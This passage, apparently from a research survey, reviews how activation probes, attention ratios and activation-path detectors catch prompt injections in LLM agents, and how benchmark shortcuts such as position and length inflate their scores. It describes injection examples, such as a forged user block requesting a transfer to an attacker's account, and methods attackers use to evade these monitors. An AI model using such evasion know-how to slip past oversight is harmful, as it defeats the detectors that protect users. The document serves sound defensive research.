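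Kale and Vishwanath examined how much such scores prove. The usual test uses the moments in a run just before the agent acts. A moment is positive if the agent has just read an injection. The negatives are the other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to another tool result. Besides the injection, the positives and negatives therefore also differ in their position in the run and in how much text the agent has just read.

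To measure the effect of these differences, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that uses no activations and doesn't read the text. It has seven inputs:

- four about position, namely the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool results so far, and whether the latest message is a tool result
- three about length, namely the lengths of the whole prompt, of the latest tool result and of all tool results together

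They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs for each of six open-weight models. The seven numbers reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that also appeared in training, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The standard probes, built with Dong and colleagues' method, scored 0.97 to 1.00. The four position numbers alone scored 0.80 to 0.86, and length accounted for the rest, since an injection usually makes a tool result longer.

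The seven numbers are content-free, so a strict structural detector may use them, but they work because AgentDojo places its injections at predictable moments, which a real attacker has no reason to do. Their AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75 when the injections were compared with harmless cases from the same moment. It stayed above 0.5 because the injected text still added length.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

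Kale and Vishwanath used two kinds of harmless cases. A clean twin is the same point in the same task, taken from a run without an attack. A look-alike is a harmless message with the attack's formatting around it.

In one example, a user asks a banking agent to pay the December bill, and the agent opens the file. In the attack, the file contains a formatted block that claims to come from the user and asks for a transfer to the attacker's account. The clean twin is the ordinary bill, with a charge for a rental car. The look-alike contains a block with the same format and the same false claim to come from the user, but its message is only that a planning meeting has moved to Friday.

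Two further cases separate the request from its formatting. One contains the attacker's request as plain text, and the other contains a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share that the probes flagged at their default threshold. The first figure in each pair is for the standard probe, and the second is for one that Kale and Vishwanath trained with added twins and look-alikes.

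| What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? | Familiar applications | New applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80% → 17% | 70% → 6% |
| Harmless look-alike | No | 98% → 11% | 94% → 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | No | 90% → 33% | 82% → 15% |
| Attacker's request as plain text | Yes | 98% → 96% | 95% → 58% |
| Formatted attack that the agent obeyed | Yes | 100% → 99% | 100% → 88% |

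The standard probe flagged nearly everything at these moments, harmless or not, because its default threshold was far too low for harmless text at the same point in a run. It had still learned something about injections, since it ranked an attack above its clean counterpart with a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones.

### What matched training data repair

Kale and Vishwanath call the added cases matched negatives because they match an attack in everything the probe should ignore. Clean twins prevent the probe from using position as a cue, and look-alikes do the same for formatting. They also added the other moments of clean runs, and the attackers' requests as plain text labeled positive, so that formatting alone would not predict an attack.

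In familiar applications, adding twins alone reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions reduced them only to 45%, so the improvement came mostly from matching the moment. Adding look-alikes alone cut false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but 37% of clean twins still set off the probe. Only adding both twins and look-alikes removed most false alarms of both kinds.

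The repair also depended on the exact formatting. All the look-alikes in the training data used one attack template. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other templates, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications and 21% in new ones. Before the repair, the same kind of probe had flagged 92% and 69%.

In new applications, the repaired probe raised few false alarms but missed more attacks, and the effect of the repair differed widely between models. To compare the results fairly, the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of clean twins. The share of attacks caught rose from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B, stayed at 91% for gpt-oss-20b, and fell by four or five percentage points for two Nemotron models from NVIDIA. For Qwen3.5-9B, it rose from 23% to only 31%, too low for a detector used alone.

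### What a shortcut costs in use

Kale and Vishwanath assume that every alarm triggers a slower second check, as in the two-stage systems described earlier. They estimate the extra checking needed for a million tool results, 1% of which contain an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would trigger about 315,000 second checks and the repaired probe about 74,000. At one second per check, this would take about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the repaired one. Since only 10,000 of the tool results contain attacks, at most about 3% of the standard probe's alarms and 14% of the repaired probe's could be real.

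Much of this difference is not visible at a stricter threshold. When the researchers set the threshold to flag 1% of an application's own normal traffic, the standard probe stopped 87% of successful attacks in new applications and the repaired probe stopped 74%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Most successful attacks score above such a threshold and most clean twins score below it, so an operator with a sample of normal traffic can avoid many of the false alarms without new training data.

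That result assumes traffic with few harmless instructions. Kale and Vishwanath projected that if half of the normal tool results contained a harmless instruction, as might happen in a busy inbox, the standard probe would need about 81,000 second checks per million tool results and the repaired probe about 45,000. They calculated these figures from measured error rates and an assumed mix of traffic, and didn't test any real traffic.

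Activations may also be less necessary than the probe's high scores suggest. Kale and Vishwanath used the same matched data to train a simple text filter that counted words and word pairs in the latest tool result. In familiar applications, the filter had an AUROC of 0.99 against clean twins and flagged only 4% of look-alikes, so it did at least as well as the probe on AgentDojo's formatted attacks. But the threshold set on the training applications worked poorly in new ones, where the filter stopped 38% of successful attacks, compared with 82% for the probe.

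AgentDojo may have inflated both methods' results in familiar applications, because it uses the same attacker account in every attack on a given application, such as one bank account number for all banking attacks. A classifier could learn to recognize the number instead of the attack. New applications share none of these accounts, which is one reason to give more weight to the results on them.

### A banner of gibberish

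The same problem occurs in agents that operate a computer, which read screenshots as well as text. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both, in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They replayed 80 recorded web tasks and added one injection to each, as a visible banner on the screenshot, text in the page's code, or text in a tool result. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page code and 0.771 for tool results.

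For comparison, they fitted a classifier to four numbers: the step, the total number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference between that length and the prompt's length at the same step without an attack. This classifier reached an AUROC of 1.000 for both kinds of injected text, well above the probe, which used 107,520 activation values.

The perfect score follows from how the test pairs its cases. If a prompt has 600 tokens without an injection and 630 with one, the difference from the clean version is 0 for the clean prompt and 30 for the attacked one. The difference is 0 for every clean case by definition and positive for every case with added text, so any threshold between 0 and the smallest increase separates them perfectly. A deployed monitor has no clean copy of the same step, so it couldn't compute this difference. The 1.000 therefore shows that the test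 is a poor measure of whether a probe recognises injections, but it doesn't measure how well prompt length would work as a detector.

A banner on a screenshot adds almost no tokens, and the four numbers reached an AUROC of only 0.614 on this attack. To find out what the probe had learned, Li and colleagues replaced the attack with each of three other banners in the same place on the same screenshot. One had gibberish of the same length, one had an ordinary instruction for using the page, and one had no text. For each replacement banner, the table shows the AUROC for telling it from clean screens and then for telling the attack from it.

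| Banner | Banner against clean screens | Attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated gibberish from clean screens as well as it separated the attack from them, but it did no better than guessing at telling gibberish from the attack. The 0.998 therefore mostly reflects whether a banner with writing on it is present. The probe may also respond somewhat to meaning, because it scored the attack higher than the ordinary instruction in 90% of the pairs.

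The test set contained only 20 attacked tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The researchers used five different ordinary instructions. The gibberish also kept the attack's mix of letters, capitals and punctuation, so the probe may have recognised the look of the attack template rather than just the presence of text. Li and colleagues added these controls after seeing the high score, and present them as a starting point for larger tests.

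A probe trained on text injections and tested on banners had an AUROC of 0.512, about the same as guessing. This is further evidence that the probe had not learned what malicious instructions have in common, since it should otherwise have done better.

### Paths through the model's activations

A conversation also traces a path through the model's activations, much as it does in an embedding space. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, used this to look for attacks that build up over several turns. At each user turn, the detector takes the activations of the last token and computes five numbers:

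- the distance from the previous turn's activations
- the cosine similarity to them, which measures how far the direction has changed
- the total length of the path so far
- the change in distance from one step to the next
- the average distance per step

The idea is that an attacker who builds trust, changes direction and then makes a harmful request moves the activations further than an ordinary user does. On 797 synthetic conversations with Gemma 3 27B, a classifier that used only the current turn's activations caught 76.2% of attacks. Adding the five numbers raised this to 93.8%, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

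How early a detector flags gradual attacks matters as much as how many it flags. Across four models, the detector flagged only 22% to 26% of attacks before the first openly hostile turn. In conversations with a longer lead-up, averaging nearly seven preparatory turns, it flagged 66% to 83% before that turn.

To limit shortcuts, Kulkarni used harmless conversations about subjects such as hacking and power-grid security, so that the detector could not identify attacks by their sensitive subject alone. He also removed the turn number from the inputs, which improved detection slightly. But the total length of the path still grows with every turn, which was also the main problem with embedding paths. A harmless conversation on the same topic with the same number of turns would be a closer equivalent of a clean twin, but Kulkarni leaves topic-matched controls to future work.

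The detector trained on synthetic data wrongly flagged 99.1% of the harmless conversations in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats. Kulkarni then retrained it on synthetic conversations, real chats and multi-turn jailbreaks. The best version, on Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 89.4% of attacks across the three sources, with a reported false-positive rate of 2.4%.

The average hides large differences between the sources. On the third collection, the four detectors caught 99.5% to 100% of attacks, but every conversation in it is an attack. When Kulkarni left this collection out of the training data, the detectors caught none of its attacks, so they may have learned to recognise the collection itself. The real chats supplied about three quarters of the harmless conversations in the test but only 17% of the attacks, so a classifier could also use the source as a clue.

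On the real chats alone, the detectors caught 52% to 58% of attacks and flagged 5% to 7% of harmless conversations. For the Qwen model, the reported overall false-positive rate is 2.4%, but the rates for the separate sources imply about 4.6%. If 1% of real conversations were attacks, about 9% of the alarms for Qwen on such chats would be genuine. An automatic text-moderation filter labeled these chats, so this part of the test measures agreement with that filter more than success against known attackers.

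The shape of the path is not enough on its own. When Kulkarni used only the five numbers, detection on the mixed test remained at 87% to 93%, but the detectors flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. Using the full activations, which carry far more information about the text, kept false alarms low.

### Attention to instructions and data

Attention offers another signal. Just before the model answers, an injected instruction may draw an attention head's weight away from the application's real instruction and towards the data. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, measure this for each head with the ratio

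ρ = I / (I + D),

where I is the share of attention that goes to the instruction and D is the share that goes to the data. The rest goes to role markers and similar tokens. If a head gives 60% to the instruction and 20% to the data, ρ is 0.75. If an injection reverses those shares, ρ falls to 0.25. The software only has to know which part of the prompt is which.

Qin and colleagues tested a probe on these ratios in six models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on four tasks, including translation and summarising. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and task, as did an older method, Attention Tracker. On Qwen3-8B, the new probe needed only about ten attention heads per task.

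These scores raise the same question as the 0.998 for banners. Qin and colleagues built their standard attacks by adding a command to the end of the data, so a head that responds to any late command would separate attacked data from clean data. A fair test would add a harmless instruction of the same length to the clean data, as with Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes. Because the perfect scores come from comparisons with clean data, they don't show how the probe would treat an email that ends with a normal request to the reader.

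Qin and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on one kind of attack could detect the others, and the AUROC was again 1.000 for every pair. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe had memorised one template. But all six kinds of attack ended with the same demand about the form of the answer, which gave the probe a common cue.

Qin and colleagues' second probe predicts whether the model will obey an injection. This is a harder task because all the training and test cases contain an injection, so the probe can't rely on the presence of extra text. Its AUROC averaged 0.953 across the six models, while the first probe's score predicted the same outcome with an AUROC of only 0.707. They conclude that registering an injection and obeying it leave different traces in the model.

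The second probe lets an application finish a user's task despite an injection that the model would ignore. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of a text, a filter based on the first probe alone rejected every attack that the model would have resisted. A filter based on both probes rejected 0% to 12.4% of them, depending on how carefully the developer had written the instructions. With both probes, 0% to 3.8% of all attacks succeeded and got past the filter.

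### Attackers who adapt to a probe

Attackers who know about a probe can search for inputs that change its score. Kale and Vishwanath cite work by Bailey and colleagues in which optimised inputs made a model's activations look harmless to monitors of this kind. Kale and Vishwanath did not test their own probes against such attackers, so their detection rates apply only to attacks that aren't designed to evade the probe.

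Qin and colleagues ran such a test on one model with one task. They gave the attacker access to the probes' scores and used an automated search to find text that would both control the model and lower a probe's score. Three of the four attacks got no successful injections past the two probes. The fourth targeted the probe that predicts obedience and reduced that probe's detection rate from 94.0% to 73.3%. The share of attempts that succeeded and went undetected rose from 0.6% to 24% (12 of 50). The 24% is imprecise because the sample is small, but the increase is large for a detector with near-perfect scores on ordinary attacks.

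An attacker needs some way to measure the detector's score. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train a similar probe on it. Outsiders can't see a closed model's activations, but they may still learn something from which of their attempts the system blocks. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on other defences worked by repeated trial and revision, and an operator makes that easier by returning a clear refusal each time.

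Some researchers argue that evading a probe would defeat the purpose of the attack. Kulkarni simulated an attacker who reduces how much the activations move from turn to turn. Detection fell below 50% only after the simulation had removed 80% to 90% of the movement in the hostile turns. He infers that an attacker who suppressed that much movement would no longer be steering the model. But the simulation changed the activations directly instead of using real messages, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to write messages with this effect, or whether they would still work as an attack.

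The argument also assumes that the signal a probe reads is the one that controls the model's behaviour. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, give a reason to doubt this. They could still read a passage's role from the activations after changing its content and format. They edited the activations during AgentDojo attacks to see which edits would stop the model from obeying. Edits at the injected text or just before the agent acted reduced the attacks' success, while edits at random positions had little effect. Edits that worked for one delivery channel transferred poorly to others, even though the role could still be read without the information that identified the channel.

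To evade the role-mismatch alarm, an attacker would need text that the model obeys as a user's request while the probe still classifies it as tool output. Such text may be very hard to find if the probe and the model's decisions depend on the same signal, but if they depend on different signals, an optimised attack might change one without changing the other. Edelman and colleagues did not optimise their attacks against the probe, so their results don't show which is the case.
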